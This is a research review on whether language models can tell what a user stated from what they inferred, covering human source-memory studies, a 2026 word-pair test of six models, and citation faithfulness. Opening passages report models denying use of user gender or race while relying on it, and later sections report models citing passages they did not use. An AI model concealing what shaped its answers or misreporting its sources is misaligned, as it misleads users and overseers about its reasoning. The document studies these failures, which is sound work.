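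After training, the models did about as well on new questions whose correct answer depended on gender as the original model did when the prompt stated the user's gender. Yet when a user asked the female version directly, it replied that it had no information about their gender and could not determine it from the conversation. The researchers read the middle layers during this refusal with a technique that shows which words the activations favor, and found strong signals for "female". They chose that example for its clarity, however. In the full test, a second model had to guess the user's gender, and such readings improved its guesses only somewhat, since a model can refuse without drawing on the fact at all. With a simpler and more effective method, in which the researchers wrote the opening of a confession and let the trained model continue it, the second model could identify the gender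 more than 90% of the time.

Cywiński and colleagues trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender, so their experiment shows that a model can use such knowledge while denying it, but not how often this happens. The model also learned the gender during training rather than inferring it from what the user wrote.

Some evidence comes from models without such training. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google recommend universities and city neighborhoods in about 120,000 simulated requests. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or references such as a charity or a sport, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers used US government data to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's racial group. Then they asked the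 chatbot, "Did my race influence your recommendations?"

When users had stated their race, the chatbots usually acknowledged that it had played a part, except to White users. When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots acknowledged this at most 7.7% of the time. Many of the denials must have been wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighborhoods to Black users and then denied that race had played a part, the neighborhoods were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no sign of race. A denial in any one conversation could still have been correct, because these figures are averages, and dialect alone had little effect. The experiment also can't show whether the chatbots were unable to detect the influence of race or had learned to avoid the subject. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may answer differently.

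The closest evidence for current models concerns what they mention without being asked. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the identities of 280 users through an email address and a short memory file, then set it tasks unrelated to the user. With well-known AI researchers, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was significant in 16.

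In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. Among the 24 models, the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned it in under 3% of cases, older models from those companies did so more often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. However, failing to mention something is not the same as denying it, and the researchers could see only summaries of the two Claude Sonnet models' reasoning in the main experiment. The system had also supplied the user's identity, so Claude had to infer only that this was the famous person of that name. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly what it knew about the user, it sometimes expressed uncertainty about that inference, as in "if you happen to be the Nico Rosberg".

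Choi and colleagues compared what a model says about its user, what its activations contain and how it behaves. They used real conversations from people who had given their gender in a survey. To find out what Llama-3.1-8B assumed, they asked it to write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept the cases where both implied the same gender. They also asked it, "What gender do you think I am?" They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that answers questions about the original's activations. The decoder matched the gender implied by the model's writing 73% of the time, more often than the model's direct answers did. The gap was small when both were compared with the users' real gender, which the decoder matched 61% of the time and the direct answers 56%.

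With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder matched the user's real gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for answers to an open question and 6% for answers to a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking a model may become less reliable as models improve. But random guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, so a score of 6% probably means the model often avoided both answers. The decoder did no better than chance either. The team could not find unbiased writing tasks to reveal the larger model's assumptions, so nobody knows how closely its answers matched its behavior.

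For attributes less sensitive than gender, asking the smaller model often worked well. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) also supports asking models directly. It prompted models to state what they assumed about a user and trained linear probes on the answers. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The stated assumptions therefore corresponded to something in the activations that could affect behavior. But a model could produce such a statement by rereading the conversation, so the result doesn't show that it was reporting an assumption it had already used.

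None of these studies asked a model whether the user had stated an attribute or the model had inferred it. Most of them looked for hidden guesses, which the model uses but denies or doesn't mention. An assistant that says "You told me you are vegetarian" when it only inferred this makes the opposite error, because it states the guess openly and attributes it to the user. Training a model to disclose its assumptions would help with hidden guesses, but it could make false attributions more frequent if the model still got the source wrong.

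## How people mistake inference for memory

People also work something out and later remember having seen or heard it. Psychologists have studied these errors for decades, and researchers who test language models have borrowed their theory and measures.

### Remembering what a sentence only implied

In the early 1970s the psychologists Marcia Johnson and John Bransford had people listen to short stories and then tested which sentences they recognized. In one story, described in Johnson's column *Reality Monitoring*, a phone rings late at night, a voice gives a frantic cry, and a spy throws a secret document into the fireplace "just in time". Listeners were likely to claim they had heard the sentence "the spy burned the secret document". That sentence was not in the story, and it may not even be true, since the spy may have been hiding the document in an unlit fireplace. Johnson, Bransford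 and Solomon published a paper on memory for such unstated implications in 1973.

Johnson explains the error as a side effect of ordinary comprehension. To follow the story, listeners combine the words with what they know about fireplaces, documents and people's intentions. Some of that knowledge then ends up in memory alongside the words. A model that stores "User is vegetarian" after a request for a vegetarian restaurant similarly adds an inference to what the user said.

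People can mistake an inference for a memory after hearing a single sentence. When told that a flimsy shelf "weakened under the weight of the books", they often remember hearing that it broke, even when the test makes them choose between the two words. In *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, McDermott examined how such memories feel by having people classify each one as something they remembered, simply knew or guessed. By this measure, the false memories were indistinguishable from the true ones. Someone may therefore sincerely say "I remember you telling me" about something they only inferred.

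How often people make this error depends partly on what they do with the sentence when they first encounter it. Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, used sentences such as one about a karate champion who "hit" a cinder block, which people often remember as "broke". People made fewer of these errors when they imagined the actions. In *Effects of repetition on memory for pragmatic inferences*, repetition made older adults more likely to falsely recognize the inference and younger adults less likely to do so. One explanation is that repetition makes the implied idea more familiar but also gives people another chance to learn the exact words.

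### How people judge where a memory came from

These results left Johnson wondering why people's memories are not mostly fiction if people add so much to what they hear. She and Carol Raye began to study how people separate real events from imagined ones, an ability they called reality monitoring in a 1981 paper. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay described a broader framework that also covers eyewitness testimony, unintentional plagiarism and fiction that people come to accept as fact.

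According to this framework, a memory has no label that gives its source. When it comes to mind, the person judges its origin from several kinds of feature:

- perceptual detail, such as a color or the sound of a voice
- context, such as the place and time
- meaning and emotion
- traces of the person's own thinking, such as the effort of working something out

Memories of real events have more perceptual and contextual detail on average, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Suppose you know that a friend is moving to Lisbon. If she told you over lunch, you may remember her voice and the restaurant. If you worked it out from her Portuguese lessons and her questions about rents, you may remember wondering what she was planning.

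People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing. They accept a memory as real if it is vivid and fits what they already believe. They can also check deliberately, by recalling related events and asking whether the supposed source is possible. For example, someone who thinks a friend mentioned her lessons over lunch might realize that they last had lunch before the lessons began. Such checks are slower and less common, and they can also fail, such as when the person gives one feature too much weight. Even a quick judgment of source takes longer than a feeling of familiarity. When psychologists limited response time, people could recognize an item sooner than they could tell whether they had seen or imagined it.

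The framework predicts more errors when an inference takes little effort, because such inferences leave few traces of thinking. An experiment with half-drawn symmetrical figures supports this. People who imagined the missing halves later had trouble remembering which figures they had seen whole, but only when the figures were easy to complete mentally. Inferring that a document in a fireplace will burn also takes hardly any effort.

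Detail is not a reliable sign that an event was real. *Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) cites a person who described a nonexistent tape recorder as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna".

### Lists with a missing word

Some of the highest error rates come from a task without a story. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read six lists of 12 words to 36 students. The words in each list were all associated with one word that was not on it. For example, the list for "sleep" began with "bed", "rest" and "awake". After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They wrote the missing word for 40% of the lists, and any other wrong word for only 14%.

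The students then rated words on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old". They judged 86% of the words they had heard to be old, but also 84% of the missing words. They rated 58% of the missing words "sure old". They called only 2% of the unrelated words they had not heard old.

A second experiment, with 30 students and longer lists, tested whether writing the words down affected later memory. The students heard 16 lists, wrote down the words they recalled from half of them, and did arithmetic after the rest. They later falsely recognized 72% of the missing words from the arithmetic lists and 81% from the lists they had recalled. Recall also made the false memories feel more real, with students saying they remembered hearing the word in 72% of the false recognitions after recall, compared with 53% after arithmetic. Repeating a false memory can therefore strengthen it, much as an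 assistant that repeats a guess may add evidence for it to the chat history.

False memories can also last longer than true ones. McDermott (1996), in *The persistence of false memories in list recall*, found that people who recalled the lists two days later produced words missing from the lists more often than words they had heard.

These percentages do not show how often people confuse inference with memory in general, because Roediger and McDermott chose lists that were likely to produce errors. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found large differences between them. The psychologist James Deese, who invented the task in 1959, had a list for "butterfly" that produced no false recalls. In his data, how often people falsely recalled the missing word had a correlation of 0.87 with how readily the listed words brought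 it to mind.

Roediger and McDermott offer two explanations. The students may have thought of "sleep" while listening and later mistaken the thought for the reader's voice, which would be a failure of reality monitoring. Or the related words may have activated "sleep" in memory without the students noticing. In that case they would not remember thinking the word, and so would have no sign that it was their own.

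### Measuring source memory

A test of source memory needs items from both sources. Suppose a person heard half of the items (external) and thought of the other half (internal). The person then labels each item "external" or "internal". A hit is answering "external" for an external item, and a false alarm is answering "external" for an internal item. Response bias is a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the item.

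Someone who answers "external" for 90% of the external items and 85% of the internal ones can barely tell the two apart. They are right about only 15% of the internal items, so their overall accuracy is (90% + 15%) ÷ 2 = 52.5%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their score on the external items alone would suggest an excellent memory for what they heard.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading if one source is more common. If 77% of the items were external, which is about the share of directly stated entries in Dash and colleagues' collection, the same person would score about 73% without being any better at telling the sources apart.

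The measure d′ ("d-prime") separates that ability from bias:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the example, d′ is 1.28 − 1.04, or about 0.25. A person who answers "external" for 55% of external items and 45% of internal ones has the same d′ but no bias. Someone who cannot tell the sources apart has a d′ of 0 however often they answer "external". Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust those rates slightly before calculating d′.

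Roediger and McDermott's first experiment shows how far d′ can vary within one test. The values below compare each kind of new word with the words the students had heard. They are based on the group's average rates, so they only approximate a typical student's d′.

| New word on the test | Students called it old | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the lists | 2% | 3.1 |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | 1.9 |
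| The missing word | 84% | 0.09 |

The hit rate was 86% in every row, so by that measure the students remembered the lists equally well. But they could hardly distinguish the missing words from the words they had heard. A test of an assistant's memory likewise needs false claims that closely resemble what users say, because an assistant could reject absurd ones without being able to tell what it remembers from what it infers.

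A related measure, the area under the curve (AUC), uses confidence ratings or other scores instead of yes-or-no answers. A researcher can turn scores into answers by choosing a cutoff and counting everything above it as "external". A lower cutoff gives more hits but also more false alarms. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen external item has a higher score than a randomly chosen internal one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students' confidence ratings give an AUC of about 0.96 for telling words they had heard from unrelated words, but only about 0.58 for telling them from the missing words.

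AUC suits linear probes because they give each example a score, and AUC measures how well those scores separate two sources without requiring a cutoff. But an assistant needs a cutoff to decide whether to write "you told me", and a bad one could lead to many false attributions even if the AUC is high.

### Seeing an event or only its aftermath

Remembering an event from the evidence it left behind is closer to what an assistant does with a restaurant request. For *Monitoring sources of event memories* (2016), Ünal, Pinto and colleagues photographed everyday actions in progress and just afterwards. One pair shows a woman blowing bubbles and then standing next to a floating bubble. Participants looked at 48 photographs for three seconds each, including 16 that showed only the aftermath of an action. In the memory test, they saw photographs of those 16 actions in progress. Half of the participants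 could answer "seen" or "not seen", and the other half had three options, including "inferred".

In the first memory experiment, 96 people answered wrongly for 36% of the actions they had only inferred. In the second, which had clearer instructions and more practice, 100 people answered wrongly for 34%. When participants with three options made errors in the second experiment, they answered "seen" about 70% of the time, and in the rest they failed to connect the action with the earlier picture.

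The two photographs of each action looked alike, which could have caused the errors. To test this, the researchers reversed the order for 20 more people, who saw the action first and then its aftermath. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for similar participants who had seen the aftermath first. So people were more likely to mistake an inference for something they had seen than the reverse. Even so, they did much better than the students with the word lists. In the second experiment, which gave people two options, they answered "seen" for 91% of the photographs they had seen and about 34% of the inferred actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.75.

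People made somewhat more errors when the evidence left little doubt about what had just happened, as with a bubble in the air, than when they had more to work out, as with a wrapped present beside some paper and scissors. In the second experiment, they judged 64% of the first kind of event correctly and 69% of the second.

Asking people directly about the source did not help, and in the first experiment it made them less accurate about the events with the closest evidence. They correctly answered "not seen" for 72% of these events when they had two options, but correctly answered "inferred" for 59% when they had three.

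Some of the confusion may arise before memory is involved. In a separate task, 24 English speakers looked at each photograph and judged, while it was still in front of them, whether they had seen or inferred the event. For the aftermath pictures, they answered "inferred" only 60% of the time. When the evidence is strong, people do not always notice that they are making an inference.

Ünal and colleagues also tested whether grammar could prevent such errors. In English, "Ali played" can describe something the speaker saw, heard about or worked out. Turkish speakers have to choose a verb ending, usually *-dı* for an event they witnessed and *-mış* for one they heard about or inferred. Half of the participants in each memory experiment were Turkish speakers, and they were no more accurate than the English speakers, despite their constant practice at marking the source of what they say.

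An earlier comparison, *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?* (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013), even found a disadvantage. Participants read 30 sentences, half in a firsthand form and half in a form that marked the information as secondhand. The Turkish sentences used the two verb endings, and the English ones added words such as "allegedly" for secondhand information. In a surprise test, participants who recognized a sentence had to choose which form they had read.

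| Group | Firsthand form correct | Secondhand form correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 62% | 66% | 0.72 |
| Turkish speakers who knew only Turkish | 65% | 42% | 0.18 |

The Turkish speakers have a much lower d′, calculated here from the group averages, even though both groups did equally well in the first column, because they answered "firsthand" for most sentences of both kinds. Tosun and colleagues suggest that speakers of a language like Turkish give more weight to firsthand information and discount the rest. Ünal and colleagues object that a verb ending may be harder to remember than a separate word like "allegedly". The test also concerned the wording of other people's statements, so the photograph experiments are better evidence about whether people confuse their own inferences with perception.

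Neither study found that compulsory source marking improves source memory. Requiring an assistant to name a source for every claim would have the same weakness as the Turkish verb endings, because the assistant would have to choose a source without being given the information needed to choose correctly. Speakers can also choose the wrong ending when they first describe an event. When Turkish speakers described the aftermath photographs in the past tense, they used the ending for indirect knowledge only 64% of the time, and 48% for the events with the closest evidence.

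### What carries over to language models

Roediger and McDermott's students could not hear the list again during the test. A language model can reread everything in its context word for word, including what the user wrote in the current conversation. If the list were in its context, a model could find that "sleep" was missing by rereading it. Human error rates therefore don't predict how often a model will misjudge statements in a conversation it can still read.

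A model that can check what the user said may not do it. It could write "you told me" because the phrase is likely at that point in a reply, much as people accept a memory because it seems plausible. Even after rereading the restaurant request, a model could mistake its own inference for something the user said, as the English speakers sometimes did with the photographs in front of them.

Stored records are different because rewriting them can remove the features the framework relies on. Records have no sights or sounds, but they can preserve rough equivalents.

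| What people use | Equivalent in a stored record | In "User is vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual detail | The user's exact words | Missing |
| Context | The date and the surrounding conversation | Missing |
| Traces of thinking | A hedge, or the reasons for the conclusion | Missing |

People usually forget such features gradually and may remember some of them for years. A memory system can delete them all in a single rewrite, which leaves the model that later reads the record worse off than a forgetful person. But software can also preserve these features exactly, which human memory cannot do, so some developers have based their memory designs on the framework.

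Vivid detail helps people tell memories from imagination, because imagined events tend to have less of it. Detail also survives in a model's records, but it is less useful there because a model can write a detailed record as easily as a bare one, whether or not the details are true. A remark like the one in Willison's summary about explicit references to Half Moon Bay is therefore weak evidence of what the user said.

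Models may not share the human tendency to remember inferences as perceptions. Training might teach a model to write "you mentioned" too readily, or to deny using information about the user, as the chatbots in Kantharuban and colleagues' study often did. A test of which error a model tends to make must include both items the model was given and items it generated. For example, it could show the model a list of word pairs and ask which words the model supplied.

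## A word-pair test of source memory in six models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested source memory in six models. Each prompt contained a word pair. Half of the pairs were complete, and the model had to copy the second word. In the other half, the second word was blank, and the model had to fill it in. The model then had to label the second word "external" if the prompt had supplied it or "internal" if the model had come up with it.

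The word pairs come from 36 lists like those in Roediger and McDermott's experiments. In an earlier study with these materials, people tended to think the experimenter had supplied words they had only imagined. An assistant makes the equivalent error when it says "you told me" about something it guessed.

### Three versions of the test

In the single-turn version, the model sees one pair in a fresh context. It writes the second word, rates how closely the two words are related, names the source and gives its confidence on a scale from 1 to 6, all in one reply. In the chained version, it does these four steps over four turns of a conversation.

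The delayed version is closer to a human memory test. The model first works through all the pairs, writing only the second word and the rating. It then gets the first word of each pair and has to identify where the second one came from. The earlier text stays in the conversation, so the "delay" consists of the other pairs and questions added since. A short version has 10 pairs and 10 questions, and a long version has 20 of each. The team ran both with and without feedback on the model's answers.

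The models were Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Meta's Llama 4, which has more parameters in total but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The test also included a second version of each Gemma model, trained to lose less accuracy when its weights are stored with fewer digits, which Google calls quantization-aware training (QAT).

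The first two versions produced 3,456 source judgments, covering 144 supplied words and 144 of the model's own words for each model and version, although the paper's methods section gives half as many of each. The delayed version produced 72,000 judgments in 4,800 runs, or 200 runs for each model and condition. The large number of runs makes the results precise for these six models but provides little evidence about others.

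### Words the models failed to copy

When asked straight away, every model correctly identified all of its own words in both the single-turn and chained versions. This was easy because the blank was in the message the model was answering or a few messages above it. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100%, so the results for supplied words are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 94.4% of those in the single-turn version and 100% in the chained one. Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% in the chained version. It missed none of its own words, whereas a model that was guessing would have missed about half, so this doesn't look like the fall to chance that the paper describes.

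Many of the errors on supplied words began when a model miscopied the word, before it was asked about the source. For example, a prompt might contain "chair" and "cushion", and the model might write "seat" instead of copying "cushion". Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. If the model then answers "internal", the scoring counts a source error because the prompt supplied a word. But the model came up with "seat" itself, so its answer is arguably correct.

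The results for Gemma 3 12B show why copying errors and source errors need separate counts. In the single-turn version, the model failed to copy 63.2% of the supplied words but named the right source for all 53 it copied. In the chained version, it failed to copy 10.4% and named the right source for 53.5% of the 129 it copied. The overall score doesn't show this shift from mostly copying errors to mostly source errors. The figures also imply that in the chained version the model answered "internal" for all 15 words it failed to copy, which was correct if the question was about the word it wrote.

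Across the six models, copying errors were the strongest predictor of wrong answers about the source. For correctly copied words, the team's statistical model predicted 90.9% accuracy on the source question for Gemma 3 12B and more than 95% for the other models with a reliable estimate.

The wording of the prompt may have caused some of the copying errors. The team ran the study with its own software, psychscanner. A psychscanner tutorial, *Reality Monitoring Task*, warns that if a prompt includes a template for the answer and the software also enforces the answer's format, a model may repeat the template's placeholder text instead of giving a word. The single-turn prompt printed in the paper includes such a template. The team has published its data, so other researchers could check whether this happened.

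An assistant can make the same kind of error about a user. It might misread the user's message "my sister is vegetarian" as a statement about the user, and then say "you told me you are vegetarian." Better knowledge of where its information came from would not prevent this error, because the model would correctly trace the claim to the user's message.

### Answers after a delay

In the delayed version, the models did better on supplied words than on their own words, the reverse of the earlier result. The table shows averages over all six models, and its last column is the mean of the two scores.

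| Delayed version | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models labeled more than 60% of the words they had generated as coming from the prompt. Copying errors do not explain this, because they can affect only words supplied in the prompt. Even when the team counted only correctly copied words, accuracy on supplied words rose no higher than 79.1%.

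Ranjan and colleagues relate the advantage for supplied words to Johnson's framework, in which memories of perceived events have richer detail. A response bias toward "external" is a simpler explanation, and the d′ values support it because they were near zero for most of the models. The clearest case is the QAT variant of Gemma 3 27B, which got all of its own words wrong in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback and all of them right in the other 24.

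Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with an average d′ without feedback of 2.01 in the short version and 1.62 in the long one. These values are better than they look, because the adjustment for perfect scores limits how high d′ can go in a short test. With five words from each source, a perfect run scores about 2.8, and a run with one mistake scores about 2.1. But some runs must have gone badly, since the standard error of 0.11 over 200 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1.6.

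Llama 4 has the most parameters in total, but it did no better than the smaller models on several measures. The team concludes that the number of parameters a model uses at a time may matter more than its total. That is plausible, but it rests on one model, which also differs from Llama 3.3 in its training and design.

### What feedback changed

In the runs with feedback, each prompt began with an assessment of the model's previous answer. While the model worked through the pairs, the feedback covered whether it had copied the supplied word correctly or filled the blank with a new word. During the questions, the feedback gave the correct source of the previous word.

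On average, this did not help the models tell the sources apart. It removed much of their bias toward answering "external", so accuracy on their own words rose by about 18 percentage points, but accuracy on supplied words fell by about 20.

Individual models changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. Llama 3.3 70B improved in the short version: its d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28, and its runs varied much less. Gemma 3 12B fell below chance, with a d′ of −0.95, or roughly three right answers in ten. Its runs varied very little, so it was probably following a consistent but wrong rule.

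Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the answers. A model that reliably gives the wrong answer may still have information about the source, since anyone who knew about the reversal could correct for it. But the layout of the prompts suggests another explanation, which the paper does not test. As the model worked through the pairs, each message that presented a new pair also labeled the previous one "perceived" or "imagined". In a sample that psychscanner prints from a Gemma 3 12B run without feedback, the first four pairs alternate between blank and supplied. If the pairs also alternated throughout the feedback runs, almost every pair appeared in the same message as the label for the opposite kind, and a model that relied on the nearest label would reverse its answers. But the paper describes the order as random, and four pairs are too few to show otherwise.

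Feedback also made copying worse. It multiplied the odds of a copying error by 3.7 in the short version and by about 5.7 in the long version, even though the supplied word was always in the newest message. The prompts with feedback were much longer, which may have made the word easier to miss.

### Confidence in an answer about the source

Even if a model sometimes names the wrong source, it would help if the model were less confident when wrong, because an assistant could then write "you told me" only when it was sure. Confidence was partly informative in the single-turn and chained versions, where it was higher for correct answers and lower after copying errors.

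In the delayed version, confidence carried almost no information about whether an answer was correct. The team compared correct and incorrect answers within each run that contained both, and the average difference in confidence was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for correct answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with feedback.

Which model was answering mattered far more. The QAT variant of Gemma 3 27B tended to give the highest ratings, even though without feedback it was wrong about its own words in almost every run. Llama 4 never chose the top rating in 12,000 answers. A threshold such as "say 'you told me' only at confidence 5 or above" would therefore mostly separate models that give high ratings from models that give low ones.

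Feedback improved Llama 3.3 70B's answers but not its confidence ratings. In the short version with feedback, the AUC for how well the ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones was 0.34, so wrong answers tended to have higher ratings. This figure combines both sources. Among supplied words alone, Llama's confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without. The low AUC therefore reflects different levels of confidence for the two kinds of word, and the ratings could still be informative within each kind. It also depends on few errors, since only runs with at least one mistake can contribute and Llama made few in this condition.

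### Whether the pairs were still in the context

The models could look back at the pairs during the delayed questions if the whole conversation was still in their context. To answer a question about "chair", a model had to find the earlier message with that word and check whether a blank or another word followed it. It didn't need a record of having "imagined" anything.

But the models may not always have received the whole conversation. The team ran them with the program Ollama and left the context length, the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once, at its default. In an earlier version of its source code, Ollama drops the oldest messages when a conversation is too long, keeping the instructions and the newest message. It records this only in a debugging log, so a researcher could easily overlook it.

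The default was probably 4,096 tokens. Ollama adopted that value in the release that added support for Llama 4, according to a copy of the release notes in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.6.7-rc1*. A data file from the study is dated November 1, 2025, before Ollama introduced defaults that can be much higher on computers with more graphics memory, which are described in its *Context length*. Those defaults came with version 0.15.5, according to the notes in *chore(deps): update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.15.5*, and version 0.15.0 did not appear until January 24, 2026, the date of PenguinPulse's *Ollama 0.15.0 Adds 'ollama launch' for AI Code Model Integration* (2026).

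The prompts printed in the paper allow a rough estimate of how long each conversation was by the last question.

| Delayed version | Estimated tokens | Within 4,096? |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without feedback | 1,300–1,700 | Yes |
| Long, without feedback | 2,000–2,500 | Yes |
| Short, with feedback | 3,600–4,400 | Borderline |
| Long, with feedback | 6,500–8,000 | No |

By these estimates, the long conversations with feedback reached the limit at about the time the questions began. Each new question and its feedback would then have pushed out roughly one early pair. By the end, most of the pairs would have been gone, and a model asked about a missing pair would have had to guess.

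Some of the results fit this explanation. With feedback, Llama 4's accuracy improved during the short version but dropped sharply during the long one. Llama 3.3 70B also improved clearly in the short version, but only weakly and erratically in the long one. But the QAT variant of Gemma 3 27B improved in both, so the pattern is not decisive. Running the long version again with a larger context would settle the question. Until then, the long runs with feedback are poor evidence that a heavier memory load or feedback harms source judgments.

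The main negative result does not depend on those runs. Without feedback, even the long conversations should have fitted in the context window, and most of the models still had a d′ near zero. Truncation also cannot explain the increase in copying errors, because Ollama never drops the newest message.

### A failure to read or a failure to remember

If the pairs were in the context, most of the models failed to find or use text they could read, which is different from lacking any record of where a word came from. Llama 3.3 70B did well with the same prompts, so the conversation contained enough information.

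Some features of the task could have made the search harder. A model's reply had the same form, a word followed by a rating, whether it copied a word ("cushion") or came up with one ("rough"). The difference was in the messages it was answering, so a model that looked back only at its own replies would not find it. The question, which asked about pairs "for which you reported the same word as word_2 or imagined it", was also awkwardly worded. The paper explains that the team kept the prompts terse to save tokens.

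The answer format added another obstacle, because the model had to give its judgment and then its confidence, with no space to write out the original pair or reason about it. A person with access to the transcript would look up the pair before answering. Asking the model to quote the earlier message and then name the source would be an easy way to separate the possible failures. A wrong quotation would indicate a failed search, while a correct quotation followed by the wrong source would indicate that the model misunderstood the question or was biased toward one answer.

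If an assistant has the user's original words in its context but does not consult them, a better model or an instruction to check first may be enough. Neither would show whether a bare record such as "User is vegetarian" was stated by the user or inferred by a model.

### From words to claims about a user

The six models were far from the best available in December 2026. A leading model could probably find a blank in a 2,000-token conversation, especially if it could reason before answering, but the study has no results for one. The software does not prevent such a test, since the sample settings in psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Example* are for GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI.

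Even a perfect score would leave most of the vegetarian example untested. The words in the study are not claims about anyone, and they all appear in the same conversation as the question. No separate process has rewritten them into a record or deleted the message they came from. Every question is about a word that appeared, so the test cannot detect whether a model attributes to the user something nobody mentioned. The models were also asked directly about the source, whereas an assistant usually writes "you told me" in passing during another task, such as suggesting a recipe.

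Coming up with a word also differs from drawing a conclusion. In the study, a blank marked every word the model had to supply, so the labels "internal" and "external" covered all the cases. An inference such as "User is vegetarian" fits neither label, because it depends on both the user's request and the model's general knowledge.

A closer test would have a user state some facts and hint at others, then ask the model which ones the user had stated. The model would have to find the right message and also recognize that a request for "a vegetarian restaurant for dinner with my sister" does not state the user's diet.

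## Citations that point to passages a model did not use

Models that cite documents name their sources as they answer, much as an assistant does when it writes "you told me". In a typical search assistant, the software numbers the retrieved passages, and the model writes the number of a passage after each statement. Researchers can edit those passages and run the model again, which makes a citation easier to test than a remark about the user.

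### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that supports this answer. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to give that answer. The model almost certainly learned this in training and could have answered without the document.

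If the model instead produced "Berlin" from trained knowledge and then attached a document that looked suitable, the citation is a post-rationalization. It may still be correct, and the reader then sees the same text as with a faithful citation. It may also be wrong, since a model that only looks for the word "Berlin" could cite another document in the example, which praises the city's nightlife.

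A later version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), includes a document about Bonn, which is no longer Germany's capital. The document might help a model answer "Berlin" even though it doesn't state that answer.

| What the cited document says | Supports the answer? | Helped produce it? | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital | Yes | Yes | Correct and faithful |
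| Berlin is the capital | Yes | No | Correct but unfaithful |
| Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes | Incorrect |
| Berlin has the best nightlife | No | No | Incorrect |

The difference between the first two rows matters when a reader cannot judge the answer independently, as with a medical question. If the answer came from the cited document, the reader can trust it as far as they trust that document, but if it came from trained knowledge, the document merely happens to agree. Most evaluations of citations check only the second column. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful.

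### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues designed a test for post-rationalization that needs no access to a model's activations:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model gave a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
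4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

A loose phrase at the end of a passage doesn't indicate which penguin is the biggest, so a model has no reason to cite that passage unless it is looking for matching words rather than information.

The team tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents, on Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had marked the passage as relevant but had not cited it, in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was a random one. These results are for one model from 2024, and the prompt may have encouraged the behavior, because it required a complete answer without citations and then the same answer with them.

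### A control without planted words

The planting test can mislead if the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) therefore added a control in which the model reads the same passages without the planted words. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and required it to put exactly one citation at the end of each sentence.

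One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. The researchers then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

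Khan and Bhuyan measure the effect of the planted words by subtraction:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

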